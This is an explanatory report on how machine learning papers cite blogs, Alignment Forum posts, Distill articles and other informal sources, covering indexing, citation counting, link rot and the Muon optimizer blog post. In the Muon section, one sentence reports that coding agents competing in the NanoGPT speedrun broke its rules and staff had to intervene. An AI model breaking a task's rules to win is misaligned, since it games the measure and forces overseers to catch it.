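# How machine learning papers cite alignment forum posts, compared with blogs, Distill articles, company announcements and social media

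## Informal sources in machine learning papers and the idea of a credibility discount

Most entries in a machine learning paper's reference list are conference papers, journal articles or preprints, which are papers made public before peer review or without it. Others are informal sources, meaning work published on the web in some other form, such as a personal blog, a company's announcement of a new model, a Reddit thread, or a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked discussion sites that carry much of the writing on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

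It is an open question whether machine learning authors trust or cite an argument less when it appears in a forum post than when the same person makes it in a blog post. The question is hard to settle because forum posts also tend to differ from blogs in subject, in who writes them and in how easily a search finds them. Some forum posts also later appear as papers on arXiv, the main online repository for preprints, which can draw citations away from the original post.

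### Peer review, preprints and speed

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones on language. At NeurIPS (2026), authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices. Other researchers in the field review it without being told who wrote it, and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. The authors respond to the reviews and discuss the paper with the reviewers, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, sums up the case. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers.

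Peer review takes many people and several months. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), as its chairs reported in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its review pool included 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML began assigning its 2026 submissions to reviewers on January 29 and set April 30 as the date for decisions, and an author whose paper is rejected has to start again at another conference. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which organises reviewing for ACL's conferences, describes its situation as a crisis. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. ACL's leadership approved a cap that ties the number of papers under review to the number of available reviewers, starting in October 2026.

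Researchers therefore post preprints and read one another's work long before a conference accepts or rejects it. Conferences have adapted to this. NeurIPS allows submissions that are already online under the authors' names, and it tells reviewers not to search for those versions. It treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when judging whether authors have dealt with earlier work, and it requires authors to cite any paper that influenced theirs.

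ACL asks authors to cite earlier research that seems sound and relevant "even if it has not been peer-reviewed", though refereed publications take priority. Authors should know all the relevant refereed work, but ACL may excuse them for missing an unpublished paper. They should cite the refereed version of a preprint, if one has replaced it, either alongside the preprint or instead of it. ACL also warns that leaving out relevant earlier work can count against a submission, however that work was released.

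These rules are mainly about preprints. ACL's word "research" is broad enough to cover a blog post, but the NeurIPS rule is about papers, so an author who took an idea from a web page has some room to decide what the rule requires. The conferences do insist that cited sources exist. ICLR (2026) checked references against bibliographic databases and a web search, had at least three people look at each paper with suspect references, and rejected those with made-up references of the kind that language models produce. A blog post that a web search can find should pass such a check even if no bibliographic database lists it, but the check does not assess the post's quality.

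Researchers cite unreviewed work partly for speed and partly because some knowledge has no formal version to cite. The best counts come from a neighbouring field, software engineering. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine literature reviews that had deliberately searched beyond academic papers. Unreviewed and practitioner sources made up 21.7% to 90.9% of the material, depending on the review, and blog posts were among the most common types. In a review of how developers structure Android apps, 38 of the 42 guidelines came from such sources. Two of the nine reviews had research questions that they could answer only from this material. Machine learning has far more preprints than software practice does, so the proportions may not carry over, but both fields have working techniques that nobody has written up as a paper.

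### Grey literature and its tiers

Librarians call writing of this kind grey literature. The most widely used definition, the Luxembourg definition, dates from a 1997 conference and covers whatever government, academics, business and industry produce in print or electronic form that is "not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added the clarifying clause "where publishing is not the primary activity of the producing body". *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) proposed a narrower version, which also requires that an item be legally protected as intellectual property and be good enough for a library or repository to want to keep it. Much social media would not meet the quality requirement.

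A workable definition of grey literature in machine learning is research and technical writing issued outside commercial or academic publishing channels, usually without formal peer review. The term covers both preprints and blogs, so "informal source" is more useful for comparing web pages with one another.

The Luxembourg definition does not concern quality. Schöpfel quotes an earlier writer on the subject, Mackenzie Owen, for whom "grey" describes only how a document reaches its readers. Researchers outside library science tend to understand the word differently. In *How scientific papers mention grey literature*, Schöpfel and Prost (2021) read 70 open-access papers from 2018 that used the term and found an explicit definition in only five. The others mostly described grey literature by what it lacks, as "unpublished" or "not peer reviewed", and Schöpfel and Prost detected a "latent suspicion"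 in many of them. The papers in the wider sample came mostly from medicine, and Schöpfel and Prost inferred the suspicion from the wording without setting out to measure it. If it exists in machine learning too, it would apply to every source in this comparison that lacks peer review, not just forum posts.

A scheme from software engineering divides grey literature more finely. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, adapted it from management research. It has two dimensions. Expertise is how far a reader can establish the producer's authority and knowledge. Outlet control is how far a publisher or host checks content before it appears, and Garousi and colleagues want the criteria for doing so to be explicit and transparent. From these come three tiers:

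- High outlet control and high credibility: books, magazines, government reports and white papers.
- Moderate outlet control and moderate credibility: annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, wiki articles, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.
- Low outlet control and low credibility: blogs, emails and tweets.

Garousi and colleagues based the tiers on their judgement of formats, not on error rates or citation counts, and they allow that a particular item can belong in a different tier from its format. The labels also tie credibility to outlet control, although the scheme treats expertise as a separate dimension. An anonymous thread is low on both, but readers of a well-known researcher's personal blog know exactly whose knowledge they are relying on, even though the blog has almost no outlet control.

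Garousi, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research*, ranked Stack Overflow and Wikipedia above other social media because these sites have informal controls and let other people edit and improve the content. They also observed that software companies almost always have someone review a technical report or white paper before posting it, but that the reviewers are often colleagues the author knows, whereas an academic journal would use independent, anonymous reviewers.

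### Five kinds of informal source

The table sets out the usual arrangement for each kind of source. Individual sites and authors depart from it.

| Kind of source | Who checks the content before it appears | Real names | How a post is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | The author, and any friends who read a draft | Usually | The author edits the page, with or without a notice |
| Distill article | Editors and outside reviewers | Yes | Readers report errors in a public code repository and the authors revise |
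| Company announcement | Colleagues inside the company | The company's name, sometimes with a list of staff | The company edits or replaces the page |
| Social media thread | Nobody, apart from a site's moderation | Mixed; pseudonyms are usual on Reddit | A reply, a deletion, or an edit where the site allows one |
| Forum post | On LessWrong, moderators at most; on the Alignment Forum, a review step for non-members | Mixed | The author edits the post, and readers dispute it in the comments |

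Two rows are a poor fit for the idea of an informal source. Distill, an online journal of interactive machine learning articles that stopped publishing in 2021, peer reviewed its articles, so it was informal only in its website format. ICLR also runs a reviewed track for blog posts, where reviewers judge, among other things, whether a post is sufficiently critical and objective about the papers it discusses.

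The Alignment Forum is the other awkward case. Its parent site, LessWrong, is a public forum where anyone can open an account. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 for discussion of human reasoning, and it increasingly covers AI. The Alignment Forum launched on October 29, 2018, replacing the older and smaller Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Its founders thought an online forum would serve a new field better than a conference or journal because it would provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", as quoted in that entry.

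The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a codebase and a database, and the LessWrong team runs both. According to the Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member. Under the rules in *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, non-members' posts enter a queue, and the forum promises a decision within three days and at least a sentence explaining any rejection. The post goes up on LessWrong immediately, whatever the decision. Readers comment and vote in public, and the votes add up to a karma score, which the Alignment Forum counts separately from LessWrong's.

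The forum's page describes this voting as a distributed rating of quality and puts the words "peer review" in quotation marks beside it. The forum does resemble peer review in that informed people read the work and say what is wrong with it. But a conference assigns reviewers to a paper, and they must write a judgement whether or not it interests them. Forum readers can see who wrote a post and may choose not to read it. Their criticism also comes after publication, so it serves more to correct posts than to control what gets published.

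The Alignment Forum exercises a sort of outlet control by restricting membership. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* says that the forum heavily vets both submissions and members. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher whom the moderators had refused describes the process as long and opaque. That researcher had co-written a forum post summarising 70 papers but, as a non-member, could not answer the comments on it. This is a single complaint from an interested party, but it bears directly on Garousi and colleagues' definition, under which criteria should be transparent as well as selective. An Alignment Forum post plausibly belongs between a blog and a Stack Overflow answer, and a post that appeared only on LessWrong is closer to the blog.

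### When a gap is a discount

The raw citation gap between two kinds of source is the difference in how often papers cite them when using their content. If *b* is the share of papers using a blog's content that cite the blog, and *f* is the same share for a forum post, the raw gap is *b* − *f*. Citation totals alone are not enough to calculate the gap, because a post with few citations may have been used by few papers.

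The credibility discount is the part of that gap, or of the difference in the weight readers give sources, that is due to venue alone. It is what would remain if the sources had the same content and author and were equally easy to find.

The gap in citation rates can be very different from the credibility discount, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 papers use an idea from a personal blog and 40 of them cite the blog, while another 100 use an idea from a forum post and 15 cite the post. The gap is 25 percentage points. If the forum author also put the work on arXiv and 20 more papers cite that version, then 35 papers credit the author and the gap in credit is 5 points. Distrust explains none of the gap if the remaining five papers lack a citation only because their authors heard the idea in conversation and looked for a source with a search engine that lists the blog but not the forum.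 But the same figures would also fit a large discount if all 20 papers that cite the arXiv version do so because their authors read the forum post first and expected a reviewer to object to it.

Forum posts could have few citations in machine learning papers even if nobody held the venue against them, because the people writing those papers may be working on something else. In *An Alignment Journal*, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, write that much foundational work doesn't suit machine learning conferences, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. They also think preprint servers and forums avoid the delays of existing venues but lose "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". These are the opinions of two people with an interest in launching a journal, and the second opinion groups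 forums with preprint servers.

A discount, if there is one, could take three forms, and each would leave different traces.

An author who uses a forum post without citing it breaks the spirit of the conference rules but runs little risk. ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines* tell reviewers to give authors the benefit of the doubt when they have missed a recent or little-cited preprint, and a reviewer would presumably be at least as lenient about a missing forum post. Identifying an omission requires showing that the author knew the post, which usually takes an admission or a close match in wording.

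**Substitution** means citing the arXiv version of an informal source, or a later paper that restates its idea, instead of the source itself. Citing a refereed version of the same work is close to what ACL recommends for preprints, so it is weak evidence of distrust. Substitution looks more like a credibility discount when the replacement is a later paper by other people.

A credibility discount can take the form of reduced weight. An author cites the post as a curiosity, perhaps in a footnote or as the origin of a term, but relies on other work for the claim itself. Citation counts can't detect this because a passing mention counts the same as a central one. Reading the sentences around each citation would help. A cleaner test would be to show readers the same text under different venue names and ask how much they believe it.

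## How web pages are indexed, counted and preserved

When a paper lists a web page among its references, the citation adds to a public count only if an academic search engine, such as Google Scholar, has a record of the page and connects the reference to that record. A forum post can therefore be cited in several papers and have no citations on Google Scholar. Readers could mistake such a low count for a sign that researchers distrust the forum.

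### From publication to a counted citation

Google Scholar finds pages with a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it reaches. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* recommends that the crawler be able to reach any article from the homepage through at most ten simple links. Menus that depend on JavaScript make articles harder for the crawler to find. Readers must be able to see the full text or the whole abstract without signing in or dismissing a pop-up.

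A site must also consist primarily of scholarly articles, which can be technical reports or drafts but not news, magazine articles or editorials. A researcher's publications page easily qualifies. LessWrong might well not, because it publishes posts on many subjects besides alignment. The Alignment Forum is more likely to qualify.

Once the crawler has a page, a second program, the parser, identifies it by looking for citation metadata, meaning machine-readable title, author and date fields in the page's HTML. Google Scholar requires all three fields. If any is missing, its parser ignores the others and infers the title and authors from the layout, taking the largest text at the top as the title and slightly smaller text nearby as the authors. A forum page also displays a site name, usernames, votes and comments, so it contains more text that the parser could misidentify than the PDF of a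 paper does.

Google Scholar stores the parser's results in an index record. It often treats documents with the same title as duplicates, so if the parser mistakes the site's name for the title of every page, most of the pages may never get a record. Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but correcting an existing record usually takes six to nine months, and can take years for very large sites.

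The parser then looks in each citing paper for a section headed "References" or "Bibliography", splits it into entries and tries to match them to the records. Nobody at Google enters or corrects the records by hand. If a record has the wrong title or author, correct references to the page won't match it. A link in a footnote probably isn't counted either, because the parser reads only the reference section.

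A Google Scholar citation count may cover more than one document. According to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, the service groups the versions of a work, such as a preprint and the later journal article, and combines their citations. It treats the publisher's full text as the primary version where it can. If it groups a forum post with a later arXiv paper, citations to either one count toward the same total. This helps the author's count, but the total does not show which version each citing paper used, which is the evidence needed to detect substitution.

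### The tags that one blogger used

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long essays on a personal site, reports getting the site into Google Scholar by adding these HTML tags to each page:

- `citation_title`, `og:title` and `twitter:title`, each with the page's title
- `citation_author`, with the author's name
- `citation_publication_date`, with the date of creation
- `citation_fulltext_html_url` and `og:url`, each with the page's address
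- `citation_fulltext_world_readable`, left empty
- `og:site`, with the site's name
- `og:type`, with the value "article"

Branwen copied the tags from websites by the writer Michael Nielsen that already appeared in Google Scholar, and was not sure which were necessary. Based on Google's rules, the necessary ones were probably the title, author and date tags beginning with "citation". The tags beginning with "og" and "twitter" mainly control how a link looks when shared on social media.

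A page may also need a PDF. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, a technical guide, calls this unclear and quotes a comment that Google Scholar ignores citation tags for an item without a PDF address. Branwen's list has no PDF tag, yet Google Scholar indexed the site, which is decent evidence that a PDF is optional, though from only one site.

Branwen also manually merges records that Google Scholar has wrongly split and checks search results for papers that use the site's material. Two blogs cited equally often could easily show different totals if only one blogger does this.

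Newer blogging tools automate much of the setup. Quarto's *Creating Citeable Articles* describes a publishing system that generates Google Scholar tags from an article's details and adds one for each item in its bibliography. Other templates print a ready-made entry in BibTeX, a reference format used with LaTeX, the typesetting system for most machine learning papers. A demonstration page from Stanford's Language Data and Reasoning Lab, *a post that can be cited* (2024), shows such an entry below the text. The software formatted the lab's name as a person's, giving the author as "Data and Reasoning Lab, Language".

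A BibTeX entry saves the citing author a minute or two and makes different papers more likely to cite the page under the same title. Whether Google Scholar includes the page depends on its crawler and parser, not on the BibTeX entry.

### Forum posts in Google Scholar

The best-documented case of Google Scholar indexing a forum is the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site about how to do the most good. Slattery reported in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* (November 2022) that a search for "effective altruism" returned posts from the forum, some under the wrong titles. A commenter who worked in search engine optimisation restricted a search to the forum's address and got about 48 results.

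The figure of 48 is weak evidence of how many posts Google Scholar had listed. According to Google Scholar, searches restricted to one site are a poor guide to coverage because they include only primary versions and usually estimate the total from a small part of the index. It recommends searching for several dozen titles instead, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so.

The commenters disagreed about why the posts had appeared in Google Scholar. The search specialist thought that Google's software could recognise a scholarly page. Another commenter, who had cited EA Forum posts in academic articles, thought that Google had found the posts through citations like these. Nobody tested either explanation. If the second is right, a post can be missing from Google Scholar because nobody has cited it, and citations would lead to indexing as well as result from it. Slattery hoped that the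 listing would lead more researchers to read and cite posts. A further commenter wondered whether it might help some posts count as reliable sources on Wikipedia, which would be odd, since no one at Google Scholar had judged them.

JP Addison, one of the forum's developers, had prepared a change that would add citation metadata. Addison worried that Google might take the tags for spam, since most of the forum's content isn't academic. The search specialist advised adding them to every post and letting Google ignore those on non-academic posts, but was relying on experience and had no documentation to support this. Addison also pointed out that many users don't post under their real names. Google Scholar would list the pseudonym, which could fail to match a reference that gives the real name.

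Another commenter on Slattery's post said that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Google Scholar for some time. An author had earlier reported on LessWrong that Google Scholar listed the Alignment Forum version of at least one post, with no citations to it. So Google Scholar did not exclude all alignment posts, but the share it listed is unknown.

### Requests for citation tools on LessWrong

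LessWrong users have asked for better citation support several times. When the site held a retrospective review of its posts from 2018, one stretch goal was to make some of them credible enough for other institutions to cite. Wikipedia and Google Scholar were the obvious targets. One reply recommended copying posts to PhilPapers, a philosophy index whose entries also appear in Google Scholar. In that user's experience, this made posts more visible but did not increase citations. Though only one person's impression, it is a reason to doubt that indexing alone would lead to more citations.

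In a later post, a user asked for a citation tool like the button on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. One commenter said BibTeX would be easy to add and mildly useful, but much less so unless Google Scholar also crawled the posts. Another user blamed the lack of a citation tool for a "non-trivial part" of the neglect of LessWrong and Alignment Forum research in policy reports, but added that most AI posts were not fit to be cited in them. Nobody gave figures for this neglect. A LessWrong maintainer was willing to accept a BibTeX tool and a PDF export if someone wrote the code.

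It is not clear whether LessWrong's ordinary web pages carry Google Scholar's tags. The documentation that LessWrong publishes for AI agents, as of September 2026, does not settle this. It lists versions of pages in Markdown and JSON, two plain-text formats that software can read easily, but no BibTeX, DOI or other citation export. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a registered code that still leads to a document after its address changes, provided the publisher keeps the registration up to date.) The pages may well carry the tags, because Addison's change would have been easy to share. LessWrong and the EA Forum have had a single codebase with separate branches since 2021, according to a LessWrong team member's comment on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*. The Alignment Forum runs on LessWrong's software, so whatever LessWrong offers is probably available there too.

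The table compares how the five kinds of source are usually indexed, counted and preserved. Authors can change some of this, for instance by depositing a copy of a blog post in a repository that issues DOIs.

| Kind of source | DOI | Ready-made BibTeX | Google Scholar record | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | Not by default | If the template prints it | Likely with the right tags on a mainly scholarly site | Depends on the software |
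| Distill article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public code repository |
| Company announcement | Rarely | On some pages | Doubtful for news, likelier for a technical report | Rarely public |
| Social media thread | No | No | Unlikely, because the site is not mainly scholarly | Depends on the site |
| Forum post | None documented | None documented | Some Alignment Forum posts, since 2022 or earlier | A revision system, at least for some LessWrong posts |

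Much research on citation takes its counts from Semantic Scholar, another academic search engine. It is unclear how consistently Semantic Scholar creates records for any of these sources except Distill articles, so its counts could differ from Google Scholar's for reasons unrelated to the source.

Forum posts are harder to find than Distill articles and blogs whose authors have made some effort to get them indexed. They are probably no harder to find than an ordinary blog with no tags, and easier to find than a Reddit thread. Findability could therefore explain part of a citation gap between forum posts and the best-known technical blogs, but it would not explain well a gap between forum posts and blogs whose authors have not made that effort.

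### Counting links in the papers themselves

Researchers can get around the indexes by searching the citing papers directly. One method is to extract every web address from the papers and count those that belong to a given site. Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2026), in *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents*, tested how well this works. Annotators read 200 arXiv papers from 1992 to 2024 and recorded 2,338 distinct addresses. The researchers then ran automatic extraction on the same papers in several file formats and compared the results using two measures:

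- Recall is the share of the real addresses that the software found.
- Precision is the share of the software's output that was correct. An address with a piece missing counted as an error.

| Input | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text of the PDF | 24% | 53% |
| PDF text plus its hidden link layer | 81% | about 60% |
| LaTeX source | 50% | 74% |
| PDF text and link layer, plus LaTeX source | 88% | 57% |
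| All six formats together | 95% | 19% |

Plain text does so badly because a reference may display only a title or an arXiv number, with the address stored in the PDF's link layer. Line breaks also split about 18% of the addresses in the sample. Language models did no better. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the addresses when given both the text and the link layer.

These error rates allow a rough correction. If software extracts *E* addresses with precision *P* and recall *R*, the papers contain about *E* × *P* / *R* real ones. An extraction of 1,000 addresses would correspond to about 740 real ones if the software read the link layer, and about 2,200 if it read only the visible text. A study that used the text of PDFs and found few forum citations might have missed most of them.

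The correction wrongly assumes that the software misses every site equally often. With the link layer included, Obadage and colleagues found 99% of links to arXiv but none of the links to Amazon's cloud documentation. They gave separate figures only for the 15 most common sites, which were mostly academic, so the error for LessWrong or for personal blogs is unknown. A comparison of forum posts with arXiv papers by this method will favour arXiv unless the researcher checks a sample by hand. The low precision matters less, because an address with its ending cut off still identifies the site.

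The other method is to search the reference lists for a word such as "arXiv" or "LessWrong". This finds references that name the site without linking to it, but misses those that give only an author, title and year. It also usually misses footnotes, which contained 11.8% of the addresses in Obadage and colleagues' sample. Informal sources may appear in footnotes more often than papers do, so the method may undercount them in particular. Searching for "less wrong" as two words also returns ordinary uses of the phrase.

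### What the large counts show

Oppenlaender (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI*, applied text matching to 11,542 CHI papers published between 1981 and 2024. References to arXiv rose from 0.03 per paper in 2015 to 4.24 in 2024. CHI is the leading conference in human-computer interaction, and its authors may have quite different citation habits from machine learning researchers.

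Reference lists grew at the same time, from an average of 28.8 entries to 88.6, so arXiv's share of all references rose less steeply than the raw count, though still from about 0.1% to about 4.8%. Oppenlaender attributes the longer lists mainly to a 2016 rule change, when CHI stopped counting references towards its page limit. NeurIPS doesn't count them either, so its page limit gives little reason to leave out a forum post.

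CHI authors also began to cite software and data. In 2024, 115 papers (10.8%) cited GitHub, and 147 (13.9%) cited at least one of five code and data sites. These are minimum figures because Oppenlaender left out footnotes, where many authors put such links. The figures suggest that authors will cite a source that lacks peer review when they need it. But people cite a code repository because they used the code, which is different from relying on a web page for an argument.

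Cao, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Open Science*, extracted links from the LaTeX source of 1,062,586 arXiv papers from 2011 to 2021. Of the 250,739 papers in computer science, the field that includes machine learning, 86,705 (about 35%) contained at least one link. A language model sorted the links into data, methods (such as code and tools) and supplementary material, based on the sentence around each link. Among the computer science links, 60,244 were to data, 119,751 to methods and 83,413 to supplementary material.

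Most citations of blogs and forum posts would fall into the supplementary group, which made up about 32% of the computer science links that Cao and colleagues found. That group also includes news stories and personal homepages, so its share is only an upper limit for blogs and forum posts, and it does not separate one kind of informal source from another.

The number of links counted per paper can depend heavily on the extraction method. Cao and colleagues found about 0.6 links per paper across the three fields they studied. Obadage and colleagues ran their own software on 364,744 arXiv papers and got about 8.8 addresses per paper for 2015 and 28 for 2022 from the PDFs, including their link layer. On the same papers, a tool that converts PDFs to structured text gave about 0.9 and 3 for those years. The two studies used different samples, but much of the gap between their counts is probably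 due to the links that many modern papers attach to almost every reference. These links usually lead to ordinary papers, so an increase in links per paper is not evidence of more citations to informal sources.

None of these counts gives a citation rate for blogs or forum posts in machine learning papers. Calculating one would require extracting links from both the PDFs and the LaTeX source of a set of machine learning papers, then matching them against a list of sites. This would still give only the numerator of the rate, because papers that use a post without citing it leave no link to extract.

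### Dead and altered pages

A reference to a web page can also fail after publication, either because the address stops working (link rot) or because the page's content changes (content drift). Together these are called reference rot. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure it. The often-repeated figure of one in five comes from a 2014 study by Martin Klein and colleagues, which covered papers in science, technology and medicine. Macgregor and Davidson give the figure as a fifth of links, but the study's title gives it as a fifth of articles.

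Content drift seems to be more common than link rot. In 2016 the same research group found that more than 75% of references to web pages led to content that had changed since the citation. A 2017 study of doctoral theses at one large university put link rot at 23% and content drift at about 50%. Many changes may not affect the point the author was citing. A crude measure would show high drift for forum pages, because every new comment changes the page even if nobody edits the post.

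In August 2022, Cao and colleagues requested every data and methods link in computer science, physics and mathematics. They found that 83.1% of the data links and 86.6% of the methods links still worked. They did not report a figure for supplementary links, the group most relevant to blogs and forums. The content at a working link may also have changed.

Institutional hosting doesn't guarantee that a page will stay available either. Macgregor and Davidson checked European repositories, the online archives that universities and research bodies run for their own papers and data, and classified over 20% as dead. About 12,000 scholarly works referred to roughly 19,000 web addresses in these archives that no longer worked. Some of the repositories had moved without redirecting readers from the old address. Links to a personal blog can break in the same way when its author changes web host. Authors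 who post on a forum avoid that risk, but every link to the forum could break at once if it shut down or changed its addresses.

LessWrong has dealt with part of the problem of content drift. *New versions of posts in Map and Territory* announces new editions of two books whose chapters are also LessWrong posts, and describes a system that keeps past versions of posts and lets readers choose between them. A link to a particular version still shows the original text after the author fixes a typo. The developer built the system for the posts in these books and planned to extend it to everyone. A citation to a fixed version would be more precise than a citation to an ordinary blog, but the citing author has to know the feature exists and copy the right link.

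Archiving helps with any kind of page. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, so a reader with the original address can look for a copy from around the time of the citation. In a 2007 study that Macgregor and Davidson also review, only about 53% of the decayed citations tested could be retrieved from the Wayback Machine, although the service has improved since then. Saving a copy when writing the citation is safer. The Robust Links approach does this and attaches the archived copy to the original link, so that readers can open either one.

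Citing only an archived copy can also affect counts, because software that sorts links by site may count the citation under the archive instead of the blog or forum. Including the original address in the reference avoids this. Archiving a page does not create a Google Scholar record for it, so a well-preserved post can still have a displayed count of zero.

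## Personal technical blogs

Researchers sometimes publish a new method only on a personal website. Papers that use the method have nothing more formal to cite, so they show what machine learning authors will accept without review. The clearest recent example is Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training). Keller Jordan and six co-authors described it in a 2024 blog post, *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*. Jordan chose not to write a paper about it, but several companies have since used it to train large language models.

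### The Muon post

At each training step, software computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, scales the change separately for each weight. Muon instead works on a layer's whole weight matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix *G*, which can be written as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the strength of the update in each direction. Muon discards *S* and applies roughly *UV*ᵀ, so weak directions count about as much as strong ones.

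Computing *U*, *S* and *V* exactly would be too slow. Muon rescales *G* to get a starting matrix *X* and repeats this step five times:

*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

The resulting strengths are very roughly 0.7 to 1.3, and Jordan found that greater accuracy didn't improve training. Jordan speculated that the weak directions matter for learning, but also suggested that equalising them might just work.

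The post ends with a BibTeX entry. Jordan's code repository, *Muon optimizer*, contains an installable version of the method and almost the same entry, which cites the blog post rather than the code. The repository's entry misspells one co-author's surname and reverses the order of another's names.

The post also changed after papers had begun to cite it. A subsection dated July 2025 credits David Carlson and co-authors with orthogonalising gradients (the operation that turns *G* into *UV*ᵀ) about ten years earlier. A reviewer might have pointed this out before publication. The dated subsection lets readers see what changed, but a paper that cited the post in early 2025 cited a version without the credit.

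### Jordan's case for speedruns

In the post, Jordan discusses what should count as evidence for an optimizer. Researchers have announced many optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW by a wide margin, but almost nobody uses them. Companies spend billions of dollars on training and would gladly switch to a better one, so Jordan concludes that the research is at fault. The usual problem is that researchers compare their method with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline.

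Jordan's remedy is to test optimizers in public contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 GPUs in the shortest time. On October 15, 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made training 35% faster and set a record. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all with Muon. Each step takes longer with Muon than with AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. Readers therefore don't have to trust Jordan if they believe that some competent people wanted the record.

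*Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) quotes Jordan's later explanation for not writing an arXiv paper. Jordan saw no relationship between being able to publish good-looking results about an optimizer and whether the optimizer works, and added, "I only trust speedruns."

Peer-reviewed work supports the complaint about baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, presented at ICLR in 2026, compared optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Its 2025 arXiv version reports that tuning the learning rate alone made a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. Muon was among the fastest optimizers tested, but speedups over a well-tuned baseline shrank as models grew, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

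That study is also evidence against relying only on speedruns, because a contest with one small model can't measure how an advantage changes with model size. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is another example. Srivastava reports that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, although a modified form later helped. At larger scale, however, Muon turned out to need ordinary weight decay.

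Contests also need people to enforce their rules. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect set coding agents to work on the speedrun, and its staff had to step in when the agents broke the rules. One of the agents' valid entries used NorMuon, a variant of Muon.

### From the blog to large models

Jordan's post listed three open questions: whether Muon would work for much larger models, whether its computation could be spread across many GPUs, and whether it would help with anything besides pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took up all three in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* and cited "this blog" for the questions.

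"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" reports that Muon's advantage shrank when larger models were trained on more text, because some weights grew too large. Adding weight decay fixed this. The paper also rescales each update according to the shape of its matrix, so that Muon can reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. With these changes, in tests on models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon needed about 52% of the computation AdamW needed for the same result. The paper also describes training Moonlight, a model with about 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

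Muon's results were less favourable in later stages of training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that another company had built, it scored 85.8 on a test of school mathematics with Muon and 89.8 with Adam, the method on which AdamW is based. They described the two methods as roughly equal overall.

The 52% figure means Muon was nearly twice as efficient, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.1-fold speedup in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* at a similar model size. Both studies tuned AdamW with some care. Muon's widespread use shows companies find it worthwhile, but not how large the benefit is.

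*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with Muon include Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. It cites six papers from the 2026 ICML and ICLR conferences with Muon in the title. It also reports that Muon makes fast progress early in training and then slows down, a weakness the blog post had not described. In its experiments, switching to AdamW for the last part of training gave better results.

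PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for machine learning, now includes Muon. For details of the algorithm, its *Muon* documentation refers readers to Jordan's post, the paper by Liu and colleagues, and *Deriving Muon*, an essay by co-author Jeremy Bernstein. PyTorch uses Jordan's coefficients and update scaling by default. It also applies weight decay, which the original code lacked and a paper added as a correction.

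Formally published work on Muon still contains mistakes. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) gives a counterexample to a convergence proof for Muon by Sato and colleagues. It also shows that constant weight decay can stop Muon from reaching the best solution even on simple problems, and that reducing the decay during training can save up to 30% of the steps.

### How papers cite the Muon post

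The post has no arXiv version by the same authors, so papers that credit the invention of Muon have to cite the post itself. Citations to a paper in place of the post are therefore much less of a problem than they are for forum posts, although a paper could still cite only Liu and colleagues for the scaled-up version.

Papers write the reference in several ways:

- *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) labels it "Blog post" and adds links to the code and the speedrun.
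- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives the authors, title, year and address, with no label. Its separate entry for the speedrun's code lists two social media handles among the authors.
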